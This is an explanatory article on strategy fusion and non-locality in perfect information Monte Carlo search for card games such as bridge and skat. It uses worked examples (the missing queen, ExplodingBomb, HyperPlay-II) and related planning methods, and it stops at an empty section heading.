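# Strategy fusion: why game search under hidden information overstates what a player can do

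## How does a program search a game when some cards are hidden?

Strategy fusion is an error that computer programs make when they evaluate positions in games with hidden information, such as bridge, poker and the German card game skat. The program treats a player as able to choose different moves in situations that the player cannot tell apart, so it rates the player's prospects too highly. The term comes from research on computer bridge in the 1990s. The error results from a shortcut that has worked very well in card-playing programs. The program guesses the hidden cards, solves the game as if everyone could see them, repeats this many times, and averages the results.

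### When everything is visible

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning that every player always knows the current state and the full history of the game (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*). A program can represent such a game as a tree, where each node is a position, each branch is a legal move, and each leaf is a finished game with a score. If one side's gain is the other side's loss, each leaf needs only one score. By convention, this is the score of a player called Max, who tries to make it high, while the opponent, Min, tries to make it low.

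Suppose a game lasts two moves. Max goes left or right, Min replies, and Max collects some points. After left, Min's two replies lead to 4 points and 1 point. After right, they lead to 3 and 2. Min will answer left with the reply that leads to 1, so left is worth 1. Right is worth 2 by the same reasoning, so Max goes right and the whole game is worth 2.

This procedure is minimax, and it works at any depth by starting at the leaves and moving up. Writing $v(p)$ for the value of position $p$:

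$$v(p) = \begin{cases} \text{the score at } p & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_{p'} v(p') & \text{if Max is to move} \\ \min_{p'} v(p') & \text{if Min is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $p'$ runs over the positions one move away. The value of a position depends only on the part of the tree beneath it, so a program can solve any position without knowing how the players got there.

The program can also skip much of the tree. Suppose it has already found that right is worth 2, and the first reply it checks under left leads to 1. It can then abandon left, because the remaining reply cannot raise left's value above 1. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning.

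### Hiding one fact

Now suppose a coin is hidden under a cup and Max calls heads or tails, scoring 1 point for a right call and 0 for a wrong one. A world is one complete way the hidden facts could be, consistent with what the player has seen. This game has two worlds, heads and tails, and the tree has one position for Max in each. Max cannot tell the two positions apart, so they form a single information set, which is a set of positions where the player must use the same rule for choosing a move.

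A pure strategy assigns one move to each information set. If the cup is glass, the two positions are separate information sets, and Max has four pure strategies: always call heads, always call tails, call the side that shows, or call the side that doesn't. Calling the side that shows scores in both worlds. If the cup is opaque, the payoffs and legal moves are the same, but the two positions form a single information set. Max's only pure strategies are then to always call heads or always call tails, and each scores in only one world.

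A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random. This matters when the opponent influenced the hidden fact. If Min places the coin and knows that Max always calls heads, Min will place it tails up and Max will get nothing. If Max instead decides by tossing a second coin, Max will average half a point whichever way up Min places the first one.

### Enough bridge to follow the argument

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, North with South and East with West. Each holds 13 cards, which they play over 13 tricks. In a trick, each player puts down one card in turn, following the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit wins unless someone plays a trump, a card of a suit that outranks the others for that deal. The winner of each trick plays first in the next.

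Before play, the players bid in an auction for the right to choose the trump suit, or to have none, by promising to take seven or more tricks. The final bid is the contract, and one member of the winning partnership becomes the declarer. The player on declarer's left leads the first card, and then declarer's partner lays their whole hand face up on the table. This hand is the dummy, and declarer plays its cards as well as their own. The other two players are the defenders.

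Making the contract matters far more than anything else. In a contract of nine tricks without trumps, declarer scores 400 for taking exactly nine, 430 for ten, and minus 50 for eight (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019, *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*). Analysts therefore often score a deal as 1 if declarer wins and 0 if declarer loses.

Declarer sees 26 cards, and the first lead shows one more. That leaves 25 unseen cards, 12 with the defender who led and 13 with the other, and there are 5,200,300 ways to divide them. Each way is a world, though the bidding makes some worlds much likelier than others. Bridge players say a deal is played "double dummy" when all four hands are visible to everyone.

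In principle, a program could avoid guessing the hidden cards by using the full tree, with its information sets, to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Bridge is much too big for that. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) count about $6.35 \times 10^{11}$ possible hands for a single player. The largest poker trees solved at the time had about $10^{12}$ states, and the bridge figure leaves out the other players' hands and all of the card play.

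### Solving a deal double dummy

When all the cards are visible, a program can search bridge much as it searches chess. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) describes a bridge program of the same name, whose solver runs minimax with alpha-beta pruning and keeps a table of positions it has already solved. Ginsberg added partition search, which stores sets of positions in the table. Suppose the search of an ending shows that only the ace, king and queen of spades take tricks because of their rank. The program can then treat every lower card as an unspecified small card, and the result holds for all endings that fit the pattern. This loses no accuracy, because the search has proved that the lower ranks make no difference there.

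With partition search, GIB solved full 52-card deals by examining 18,000 positions on average, which took about a second on the computers of the time. The conventional solver that Ginsberg used for comparison generally could not finish a full deal. Bo Haglund later wrote a very efficient double dummy solver that also uses partition search, and Cazenave and Ventos use his solver in their experiments.

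### From one solved deal to a choice of card

A real declarer doesn't know the deal, but a program can make one up. Filling in the hidden facts with a guess, so that the game can be searched as if nothing were hidden, is called determinization. Perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC) does it many times over. In Ginsberg's card-selection algorithm the program has a set $M$ of cards it could play, and proceeds as follows:

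1. Build a sample $D$ of complete deals that fit the bidding and the cards played so far.
2. For every card $m$ in $M$ and every deal $d$ in $D$, play $m$ in $d$ and solve the rest double dummy. Call the resulting score $s(m,d)$.
3. Choose the card with the largest total, $\sum_{d} s(m,d)$.

Suppose the contract is the nine-trick one above and the sample holds five deals. Playing one card leads to exactly nine tricks in four deals and eight in the fifth, for a total score of $4 \times 400 - 50 = 1550$. Playing another leads to nine tricks in three deals and eight in two, for a total of $3 \times 400 - 2 \times 50 = 1100$, so the program plays the first card.

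GIB normally samples 50 deals, so with 13 cards to choose from it may have to value 650 positions for one decision. It needs an exact score for each position, not just a ranking of the cards within each deal, because the ranking may be reversed in other deals and the total depends on the size of the differences. Partition search helps again, since two different cards often lead to positions covered by the same table entry.

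The first step contains most of the bridge knowledge. GIB translates the auction into constraints on each hand, such as how many cards of a suit a player must hold, and deals at random within the suit-length limits. It discards deals that break the other constraints, then uses its own bidding module to check that the players would have made the same bids in the remaining deals. This takes a second or two.

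Ginsberg wanted to test the play in the same way, by checking whether each player would have chosen the same cards in the imagined deal, but the card-selection algorithm would have had to run inside itself. GIB weights the deals instead. Suppose West did not play the king, and this would have been a mistake in 80% of the sampled deals where West holds it. Ginsberg takes this as odds of 4 to 1 that West doesn't have the king. (If the odds were even beforehand and West never errs, Bayes' rule gives at least 5 to 1.) The program gives each deal a matching weight $w_d$ and maximises $\sum_{d} w_d\, s(m,d)$.

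David Levy proposed the method for bridge in 1989, in "The Million Pound Bridge Program". Ginsberg credits Levy with the idea but says he does not seem to have noticed its problems. GIB, introduced in 1998, was the first strong program built on the method. According to Ginsberg, every competitive bridge program then switched from imitating human technique to searching.

PIMC is appealing because it can use, unchanged, the fast search methods developed over decades for chess and similar games, where the whole position is visible. Anyone with a fast solver for the version of a card game with all hands visible needs only a way to deal plausible hands. *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games* (2025), a study of skat, still describes PIMC as state of the art for games with hidden information, and *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) lists determinized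 searches for the collectible card games Magic and Hearthstone.

### How much do the opponents know?

In a deal solved double dummy, the defenders see everything. Real defenders don't. Bridge writers have long made the same simplification on purpose, and it has a formal version, the best defence model. Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, present a reduced form of games with hidden information and note that, for bridge, it corresponds to the model that expert texts typically analyse. Long (2011), in *Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player*, lists its three assumptions:

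- Min has perfect information and Max does not.
- Min chooses a strategy after Max has chosen one.
- Max uses a pure strategy.

Ginsberg gives three reasons why the first assumption is roughly fair in bridge. The side with more high cards usually wins the auction, so the defenders have fewer high cards and can work out each other's holdings more accurately than declarer can. The defenders also signal to each other by the cards they play. An unnecessarily high card, for instance, often means that the player holds an even number of cards in that suit. Finally, good defenders try to signal only information that helps their partner more than it helps declarer.

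His third reason comes from records of human play, in which Ginsberg counted how often players chose a card that was a mistake when judged with all four hands visible. From the fourth trick onwards, declarers made more of these mistakes than defenders. This is decent evidence for the assumption in the middle and end of a deal, but it doesn't support the assumption in the first two or three tricks, when the defenders have had little chance to exchange signals.

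Long points out that a move sure to win under the best defence model is also sure to win in the real game, but that the model rejects moves that would often succeed against an opponent who cannot see the hidden cards. Cazenave and Ventos describe a declarer whose king of spades is worthless double dummy, because East always captures it with the ace. In actual play, declarer can lead a small spade from dummy, and East may well not play the ace, in which case the king takes the trick. Ginsberg regards deals that depend on this kind of uncertainty as exceptions in bridge, but he does not extend the claim to poker, where a player has to exploit what the opponents don't know.

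Restricting Max to pure strategies can also lower the average result Max can guarantee. *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024) gives an example of a small game with five equally likely worlds and a fully informed Min. Max's best pure strategy guarantees an average of 2/5, while choosing at random among all four pure strategies guarantees 1/2.

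Like the model, PIMC assumes that the defenders can see every card, and it assumes the same of declarer after the current play. Declarer's current card must be the same in every sampled deal, because the program adds up each card's scores across the whole sample before choosing. After that, the program treats each deal as a separate double dummy problem. On declarer's next turn, the solver picks the best card for that deal alone, and it may pick a different one in another deal where declarer would see exactly the same cards. In Long and colleagues' terms, PIMC ignores information sets at every node except the root of its search.

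## What is strategy fusion, and why does it inflate a position's value?

Frank and Basin traced the weakness of sampling methods to two problems, one of which they named strategy fusion. Long and colleagues explain that it arises because PIMC lets the player use a different strategy in each world, although the player must make the same choice throughout an information set.

Playing differently in different worlds is sometimes correct. If a defender plays the missing queen before declarer has to guess where it is, declarer can tell the worlds apart and should use that information. Strategy fusion occurs when the search uses a difference between worlds before the player could have noticed it.

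### A tree with two worlds

Long and colleagues illustrate the error with a small game that has two worlds, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Max starts by going left or right. Going right wins in both worlds. Going left leads to a second choice, between moves *a* and *b*, and Max still doesn't know the world when making it. Move *a* wins only in world 1, and *b* wins only in world 2. If the worlds are equally likely, the results are:

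| Max's play | World 1 | World 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Left, then *a* | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Left, then *b* | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Left, then whichever move wins | +1 | +1 | +1 |

PIMC uses the last row as its value for going left, but Max can't play that way without knowing the world. Choosing between *a* and *b* at random also averages 0, so going left is worth 0. Its clairvoyant value, the average result Max would get if Max learned the true world before making later moves, is 1.

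PIMC therefore rates left and right as equally good. If it breaks ties at random, it goes left half the time and loses half a point per game on average. After going left, it correctly values the second choice at 0, since *a* and *b* each win in half the worlds. The estimate has dropped from 1 to 0 even though Max has learned nothing and the opponent has done nothing.

### The inequality behind the bias

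The same thing happens in any game of this kind. Leave the opponent out for the moment. Let $p(w)$ be the probability of world $w$, and let $u(s,w)$ be Max's result from following plan $s$ in that world. A plan fixes one move for each information set, so it can respond to anything Max sees along the way, but not to anything that stays hidden. The best average Max can achieve is

$$T = \max_s \sum_w p(w)\,u(s,w),$$

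while the clairvoyant value is

$$C = \sum_w p(w)\,\max_s u(s,w).$$

$T$ and $C$ differ only in where the maximum is taken. For $T$, Max chooses one plan, whose value is then averaged over the worlds, whereas for $C$, Max chooses a plan separately in each world.

$C$ is never smaller than $T$. In each world $w$, the result of any plan $s$ is at most the best result available in that world, so the plan's average over the worlds, weighted by $p(w)$, is at most $C$. This is true of every plan, including the best one, whose average is $T$.

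If $s^*$ is a plan that achieves $T$, the gap is

$$C - T = \sum_w p(w)\left[\max_s u(s,w) - u(s^*,w)\right].$$

None of the terms can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when $s^*$ is the best plan in every world that could be the true one. This happens in bridge when, for example, declarer has the ace, king and queen of a suit in one hand and three small cards in the other, with no trumps. Playing the three top cards takes three tricks however the defenders' cards lie. Declarer has nothing to guess, so double dummy analysis values the suit correctly.

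Decision theorists call $C - T$ the expected value of perfect information. It is the most points that a player who cares only about the average result should give up to learn the true world before choosing. For the left move in the two-world tree, this is 1 point. If world 1 instead had a probability of 0.9, Max could go left, play *a* and average $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the information would be worth only 0.2. If world 1 has probability $p$, the gap is twice the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so it is largest when the two worlds are equally likely.

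PIMC's estimate includes the value of this information even though the player has not obtained it. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing*, a paper on programs that play unfamiliar games from their rules alone, reports the criticism that sampling methods "value information at zero". This is part of the same problem, because if the search already assumes that the player will know the world, finding out more about it cannot raise the estimate.

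### Why a larger sample doesn't help

With $N$ sampled worlds $w_1, \dots, w_N$, PIMC estimates the value of the current move $m$ as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V(m,w_i),$$

where $V(m,w)$ is the value of the position after $m$ when everything in world $w$ is visible. As $N$ grows, this average settles on the clairvoyant value of $m$. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

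Sampling more deals reduces the random error in an estimate but not any error from strategy fusion. Suppose a card leads to a made contract in half of all worlds, judged double dummy. The estimate's standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 sampled deals and 0.7 points with 5,000, but any error from strategy fusion stays the same size. The two-world tree has no sampling noise, because every sampled world gives +1 for going left. The estimate is therefore the same wrong value however many worlds are sampled.

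Other researchers had suggested that a program could handle bridge's hidden cards by examining a "statistically significant subset" of the possible deals. Frank and Basin argued that programs using this method must play suboptimally, both in theory and in practice.

Better inference about the hidden cards doesn't generally remove the error either. When GIB gives some deals more weight than others, it changes the probabilities $p(w)$. This removes the error only if one plan is best in all the remaining worlds, as when only one world is left.

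### The missing queen

Cazenave and Ventos illustrate strategy fusion with a bridge hand from Ginsberg. The dummy, North, holds the king, jack, 10 and 7 of spades, and declarer, South, holds the ace, 9, 8 and 6. Each hand has four spades, so declarer can take at most four tricks in the suit. The defenders hold the queen and four small spades, and only the queen could take a trick.

Declarer can try to trap the queen with a finesse, which means leading so that the defender who holds it has to play before one of declarer's two hands. Play goes clockwise, so if West has the queen, declarer leads the 9 from South. If West plays the queen, dummy's king captures it. If West plays low, so does dummy, and the 9 wins because East has nothing higher. If East has the queen, declarer leads the jack from dummy and plays the ace from South only if East plays the queen. With either finesse, declarer takes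 four tricks if the queen is where declarer hopes, and three if it isn't.

A double dummy solver has access to the queen's location and always plays the finesse that works, so PIMC counts four spade tricks in every sampled deal. Cazenave and Ventos put declarer's real chance of four tricks at 50%. At that rate the suit is worth 3.5 tricks on average, and knowing where the queen is would be worth half a trick.

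Declarer can improve the odds slightly by playing the ace first, which captures the queen if East holds it alone, and then finessing against West if the queen hasn't appeared. With no other information about the defenders' hands, this raises the chance of four tricks to about 53%, still far below PIMC's estimate of 100%.

The error can affect the auction as well as the play. Ginsberg's program tests a bid by projecting how the auction will continue in each sampled deal and scoring the final contract double dummy. In this hand, North and South also have the ace, king and queen of each of the other three suits, which give them nine more tricks. Double dummy, they take all 13 tricks however the defenders' cards lie, but in actual play they are sure of only 12.

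Suppose they are choosing between a contract of 12 tricks and one of 13, both without trumps. On the scale where a nine-trick contract scores 400, the 12-trick contract scores 990, or 1,020 if declarer takes all 13. The 13-trick contract scores 1,520 if it succeeds and minus 50 if declarer falls one trick short. Double dummy scoring compares 1,520 with 1,020 and favours the larger contract. With a 50% chance of guessing right, the larger contract averages 735 and the smaller one 1,005. The larger contract has the higher average only if the chance of guessing right is above about 68%. Cazenave and Ventos make the general point that this hand can mislead a program in the auction, because the program treats a contract that depends on a guess as certain.

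### An upper bound when the opponent sees everything

The inequality above left out the opponent. Under the best defence model, Min knows the true world and Max doesn't. Let $V(w)$ be the value of world $w$ when both sides see everything, and let $u(s,t,w)$ be Max's result when Max follows plan $s$ and Min replies with $t$. Max's value under best defence is then

$$B = \max_s \sum_w p(w)\,\min_t u(s,t,w).$$

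Min can always use the defence that would be best if all the cards were visible. In world $w$, this defence holds Max to $V(w)$ even when Max can see everything. Taking information away from Max leaves Max with no new moves, so Max cannot do better than $V(w)$ without it. Min may also have an even stronger reply to Max's particular plan. Averaging over the worlds gives

$$B \le \sum_w p(w)\,V(w) = C.$$

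So the clairvoyant value is an upper bound on what Max can achieve against a fully informed opponent. The bound still holds if Max chooses a plan at random, since the same defence limits every plan Max might choose.

Cazenave and Ventos's search algorithm, αμ, has a setting for how many of Max's moves must be the same in every world. At a setting of one, the algorithm is PIMC. Each increase makes Max commit to one more move before the averaging, so the estimated chance of winning can fall but not rise. They write that a world lost at a node "can never become won". In the two-world tree, raising the setting from one to two lowers the value of going left from 1 to 0.

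Recording which worlds Max can win in doesn't solve the problem. Ginsberg analysed a search that labels each position with the set of worlds where declarer makes the contract. At declarer's turn, the search takes the union of the sets for the positions that each possible play leads to, and at the defenders' turn it takes their intersection.

In the 13-trick contract with the missing queen, finessing against West wins in the worlds where West has the queen, and finessing against East wins in the others. The search takes the union of these two sets of worlds, which contains every world, so it labels the contract a certain win even though neither finesse wins in every world. Ginsberg proved that this search always returns the set of worlds in which declarer could win with all the cards visible, a result he calls "exactly what we wanted not to prove". The union causes strategy fusion because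 it combines the wins from different plays without recording that declarer can make only one of them.

### When the estimate is too low

PIMC also ignores the opponent's uncertainty. Suppose Max places a coin under a cup, Min calls heads or tails, and Max scores 1 point if the call is wrong. In every determinization Min sees the coin and calls correctly, so PIMC gives the game a value of 0. In the real game, Max can place the coin at random and average half a point. This is strategy fusion on Min's side, since the search lets Min make different calls in worlds that Min can't tell apart.

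In one bridge deal, West is leading clubs and South has to discard from other suits. South's king of spades is worthless double dummy, so PIMC rates keeping it no higher than keeping a worthless small card and, as Cazenave and Ventos point out, may throw the king away. If a real East failed to play the ace one time in four, keeping the king would be worth a quarter of a trick on average.

Ginsberg notes that human declarers often try to set the defenders problems of this kind, and that counting double dummy mistakes does not measure the benefit. PIMC's estimates also leave it out, since a play that works only because a defender cannot see the cards has no advantage in a sample where the defender can see them.

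Let $R$ be the equilibrium value of the real game, in which Min has only the information that the rules allow. Then PIMC's total error, with enough samples to remove the noise, is

$$C - R = (C - B) - (R - B).$$

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the amount by which PIMC overrates Max against a fully informed opponent. The second is what Max gains because Min knows less and because Max may choose at random, which the best defence model does not allow. PIMC overrates the position if the first is larger and underrates it if the second is larger. In the missing-queen hand, the defenders' uncertainty gives declarer little help with the guess, so the estimate is too high. In the coin game, Max has nothing to guess, so the estimate is too low.

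### A wrong value and a wrong move

A program can overrate a position and still play it correctly, because its choice depends only on how the moves compare. Long and colleagues say that strategy fusion causes a mistake in play only when one part of the tree contains alternatives that do well in opposite worlds, like *a* and *b*, and a move elsewhere is guaranteed to be better. If going right in their tree led to a certain loss, PIMC would correctly go left, but it would still value the game at 1 when it is worth 0.

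The mistake can be worse than it is in their tree, where a guaranteed win on the right ties with the clairvoyant value of 1 on the left. If PIMC breaks that tie at random, it loses 0.5 points per game on average. Suppose instead that going right guarantees a payoff $x$ between 0 and 1. PIMC then always goes left, because the clairvoyant value is higher than $x$, but left is actually worth 0, so it loses $x$ points per game. When $x$ is 0.9, it loses 0.9 points per game instead of 0.5.

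If both moves led to an equally hard guess, PIMC would overrate both by the same amount and still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong when one move leaves a guess for later and another avoids the guess for a slightly lower possible score. In the bridge example, the 13-trick contract depends on finding the queen, while the 12-trick contract has a lower maximum score but is safe wherever the queen is.

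## Why does such a search put off decisions and ignore the value of finding out?

PIMC values every move as if the player will know all the hidden facts from the next turn onwards. A player who was about to learn everything should postpone a guess and shouldn't give anything up for a hint. PIMC recommends the same choices even when the player isn't about to learn anything.

### Four ways to play for a queen

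Ginsberg describes a contract that depends on the queen of spades, which West and East are equally likely to hold. Declarer has four lines of play:

| Line | Makes the contract | PIMC's value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | if West has the queen | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | if East has the queen | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | if declarer guesses right later | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | wherever the queen is | 1 | 1 |

Lines A and B settle the guess with the current card, so PIMC values them correctly. Line C leaves the guess to a later card, and the double dummy solver always guesses right, although the line's real value is 1/2 if declarer learns nothing in the meantime. PIMC therefore can't distinguish C from D and chooses between them at random, so declarer makes the contract three times in four instead of every time.

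The same comparison may come up again on the next card. If declarer can still wait, waiting scores 1 and guessing scores 1/2, so the program won't guess until it has no alternative. The harm depends on how long D stays available. A program that breaks ties evenly misses D half the time if D is available only for the current turn, but only one time in eight if it stays available for three turns.

Ginsberg found that some of GIB's mistakes on a set of problem deals came from failing to gather information, but most came from failing to combine several chances in one plan, as D does. An analyst who checks the play with all four hands visible can easily attribute such a mistake to the wrong card. Postponing the guess loses nothing in that analysis, so the error shows up only when declarer later guesses wrong.

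### Finding out by accident

Good bridge players also postpone guesses, but they use the time to learn about the defenders' cards. In the 13-trick contract with the missing queen, an expert first plays the nine winners in the other suits and watches which suits each defender runs out of, because this helps show how many of the five missing spades each defender was dealt.

If one defender began with three spades and the other with two, the defender with three has the queen three times in five. If the spades are split four and one, declarer can always capture the queen, because playing one top spade either captures it or shows that the defender with four spades has it. A declarer who learned the exact count would take every trick about 73% of the time, compared with 53% without it, but the play of the other suits often reveals only part of the count.

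PIMC gives this plan the same score as leading the 9 of spades at once, 13 tricks in every sampled deal. Neither lead settles the guess, since dummy can still play high or low on the 9. If the program happens to play the other suits first, it can use what it learns, because its later samples will fit the cards it has seen. Ginsberg accepts that deferring decisions can gather information inadvertently, but expects it to gather far less than other approaches might.

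### A hint that costs something

PIMC is indifferent to free information and rejects information that requires giving up points. Suppose a player can either give up $c$ points to learn the true world before making a decision, or make the same decision without knowing it. Let $V(w)$ be the value of that decision in world $w$ when everything is visible. PIMC scores the first option as $V(w) - c$ and the second as $V(w)$, so learning the true world looks worse by exactly $c$ in every world, however useful the information is. The real benefit of learning it is the value of the information minus $c$.

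Schofield and Thielscher illustrate the problem in *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing to Incomplete-Information Models* with a small game called ExplodingBomb. The computer arms a bomb at random with a red or a blue wire. The player may ask which wire it used or wait, and then has to cut one. Cutting the right wire scores 100 after waiting and 90 after asking, and cutting the wrong wire scores 0. Asking guarantees 90, while waiting and guessing averages 50.

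| First move | Real value | With the wire visible | HyperPlay | HyperPlay-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 90 | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Wait | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When the wire's colour is visible, the answer is useless and asking only loses 10 points. HyperPlay, the earlier of two programs that Schofield and Thielscher tested, also chooses to wait. They explain that the program treats the wire's colour as known in each sampled world. If it solved each world, that would produce the table's 90 for asking and 100 for waiting. But HyperPlay finishes each sampled game with random moves, so it cuts the right wire half the time whether or not it has asked. Its scores of 45 and 50 come from ignoring the answer, not from assuming that the player already has it. Both errors lead to the same choice because they make asking look 10% worse than waiting.

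A player who thinks one wire is more likely should still ask unless that wire's probability is above 90%. A search with the wire visible would not ask, even if asking lost only one point.

### Games designed to test for this

The 2012 Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence hosted a competition in general game playing, where programs are given only the rules. The organisers included three games designed to test whether a program could value information. According to *General Game Playing with Imperfect Information* (Schofield and Thielscher, 2019), no competitor could. Few programs for games with hidden information existed at the time, but the published methods all sampled possible worlds and searched each with everything visible.

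In NumberGuessing, the player must find a number from 1 to 16. It can ask whether the number is less than some value, or announce that it is ready to guess. Four well-chosen questions are enough, and the score starts to fall only after five moves. HyperPlay immediately announces that it is ready and guesses at random, so it is right one time in 16.

In BattleshipsInFog, two players each have a ship on their own four-by-four grid. On each turn a player can fire at a square, move, or scan for the enemy ship. A scan reveals the ship's exact position, but the opponent learns of the scan. HyperPlay just fires at random. It gives scanning no value, because every world it samples already contains a position for the enemy ship. It also doesn't move its ship after the opponent scans, because its evaluation assumes that the opponent always knew where the ship was.

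BankerAndThief tests whether a player can keep a secret. The banker divides $100 between two banks, one of which has a faulty alarm, and keeps whatever is left in that bank at the end. A thief who identifies it can take everything inside. As banker, HyperPlay puts all the money in the bank with the faulty alarm, so the thief can tell which one to rob.

### Why the search gives secrets away

Since the opponent sees everything in each sampled world, PIMC will reveal a secret to save any cost, however small.

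Schofield and Thielscher isolate this in a game called Spy vs. Spy, where the player who arms the bomb decides whether to tell the other player which wire to cut. Hiding this information carries a 20% penalty. HyperPlay scores telling at 60 and hiding at 40, so it always tells. But telling is worth only 20, because an opponent who knows the answer will cut the right wire. Hiding is worth about 40 even after the penalty, because the opponent has to guess.

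Secrecy matters in bridge from the auction onwards. Ginsberg notes that experts often avoid a bid that would describe their hand too well, since the defenders hear it too, and that GIB's bidding method leaves this out. The same problem affects choices that look trivial, such as whether declarer wins a trick with the king or the queen of a suit when both are in the closed hand. The two cards are equivalent double dummy, but the defenders may draw different conclusions depending on which one they see.

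### Giving the simulated players less information

Schofield and Thielscher's second program, HyperPlay-II, still samples worlds, but it no longer plays out each one as if everything were visible. They call this lifting the samples to models with incomplete information. To value a move, the program does the following:

1. It takes a sampled world and replays the game from the start as if that world were the true one, giving each simulated player only the observations that the rules allow.
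2. It makes the move it wants to value and continues the game. At each turn, the simulated player whose move it is builds its own sample of worlds from what it has observed, and chooses one move for the whole sample.
3. It records the final score and averages over the sampled worlds.

In ExplodingBomb, a simulated player who has asked sees the answer, samples only worlds that fit it, and cuts the right wire. A player who has waited still has both worlds in its sample and has to guess. The program therefore values asking at 90 and waiting at about 50, which are the real values. The program has to replay the game from the start because the opponent's knowledge depends on the whole history, and the opponent may still think some worlds are possible that the real player has ruled out.

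HyperPlay-II also scans before firing in BattleshipsInFog, and in NumberGuessing it comes close to the score of a perfect questioner. As the banker it puts $40 in its own bank and $60 in the other, so that a greedy thief goes to the wrong one. The trick depends on the thief being greedy, because a thief who expected it would rob the bank with less money.

The method multiplies the work, because each simulated decision requires another round of sampling. In one example, Schofield and Thielscher calculate that HyperPlay would visit 1,280 positions and HyperPlay-II would visit 2,048,000 with the same settings. In their experiments, however, HyperPlay-II needed much smaller samples to play its best, and its total work was about the same as HyperPlay's.

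HyperPlay-II simulates ordinary HyperPlay players, which don't give anything up to gain information. It can therefore account for the benefit of asking a question now, but it undervalues a plan that involves a sacrifice to learn more later. Schofield and Thielscher describe another limitation in a cooperative game where one spy sees the wire and can only signal a colour to the other. The obvious signal is the wire's colour, but the rules don't connect the signal to the wire, and HyperPlay-II can't establish the convention.

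### The same error without an opponent

In ExplodingBomb, the player has to act without seeing the wire but faces no opponent. Planning researchers call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). After each action, the planner receives an observation that gives incomplete information about a hidden state. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains that the planner can summarise its history as a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each state $s$ given all actions and observations so far.

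Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut for such problems called QMDP. It chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the planner can see the state from then on. With worlds in place of states, this is PIMC's rule.

Hindsight optimisation also fixes every future chance event before solving, which QMDP does not. Suppose a planner can wait a turn and then call heads or tails, scoring 1 point if correct. If the coin is already under a cup, both methods give waiting a value of 1. If the coin is tossed after the call, QMDP gives the correct value of 1/2, but hindsight optimisation still gives 1.

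Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, argue that neither method will give up reward to gain information. Their example has two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door earns 100 and opening the other earns 0. Listening subtracts 1 from the reward and reveals where the tiger is. But the rule they give for both methods scores each door at 50 and listening at $100 - 1 = 99$, so the planner would listen, though only because listening is the one way to put off the choice. If the planner could also wait with no penalty, waiting would score 100, and the planner would wait on every turn and never open a door.

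Hindsight methods work much better when the planner's actions don't affect what it learns. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (Strauß, Rottkamp et al., 2024) builds on hindsight planning to guide drivers to parking spaces in a city where sensors report which spaces are free. The reports arrive whichever way the driver goes, so drivers don't have to make a detour to look.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) shows that the loss from one hindsight choice is at most the amount by which the method overrates the chosen action, minus the amount by which it overrates the best one. For Ginsberg's lines C and D, this bound is $1/2 - 0$, which equals the actual loss from choosing C. In a hiring problem where candidates arrive one at a time, choosing by hindsight values came within 3% of the best possible average. The paper also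 proves that in other problems the loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

Operations researchers have a way to correct the inflated value. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, review the method, which lets the planner see the future but charges for using it. It grew out of work on pricing options, where an investor who knew future prices would always sell at the best moment. Let $z(s,w)$ be the charge for following plan $s$ in world $w$, with a negative charge meaning a refund. The charges must average zero or less for every plan that uses only what the planner could really know. The best such plan then keeps at least its full average $T$, and choosing separately in each world can only add to it:

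$$T \le \sum_w p(w)\,\max_s\,[u(s,w) - z(s,w)].$$

Suppose a player has to guess which of two equally likely worlds is true, and scores 100 if right and 0 if wrong. The real value is 50. Now charge the player for a right guess and refund the same amount for a wrong one. A player without foresight is right half the time and pays nothing on average, so the charge is allowed. A player who can see the world takes whichever result is better:

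| Charge or refund | Right guess | Wrong guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

With no charge, the bound equals the clairvoyant value. With a charge of 50, foresight has no benefit, and the bound equals the real value. A charge of 80 is too high, and the player does better by guessing wrong on purpose.

The ideal charge in this example is the actual score minus the 50 that an uninformed guess earns on average. Brown and Smith point out that calculating it in general requires the value function of the original problem, which is usually unknown, so practitioners use an approximation. A poor approximation loosens the bound but keeps it valid, so the method can still show whether a strategy is worth improving. If a strategy averages 48 in simulation and the bound is 52, no other strategy can beat it by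 more than 4 points. With an uncorrected bound of 100, we would learn almost nothing.

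## What is non-locality, and why does it remain when strategy fusion is removed?

A search that makes the player choose one move for each information set has no strategy fusion, but it can still choose badly because of non-locality, the second of the two problems that Frank and Basin identified. Non-locality means that the best choice at a position can depend on parts of the game tree outside that position's subtree. This doesn't happen in chess, where the value of a position depends only on the moves that can follow. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on adapting the game-playing program AlphaZero to hidden information, still lists strategy fusion and non-locality as the two fundamental problems of PIMC.

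### Keeping a separate result for each world

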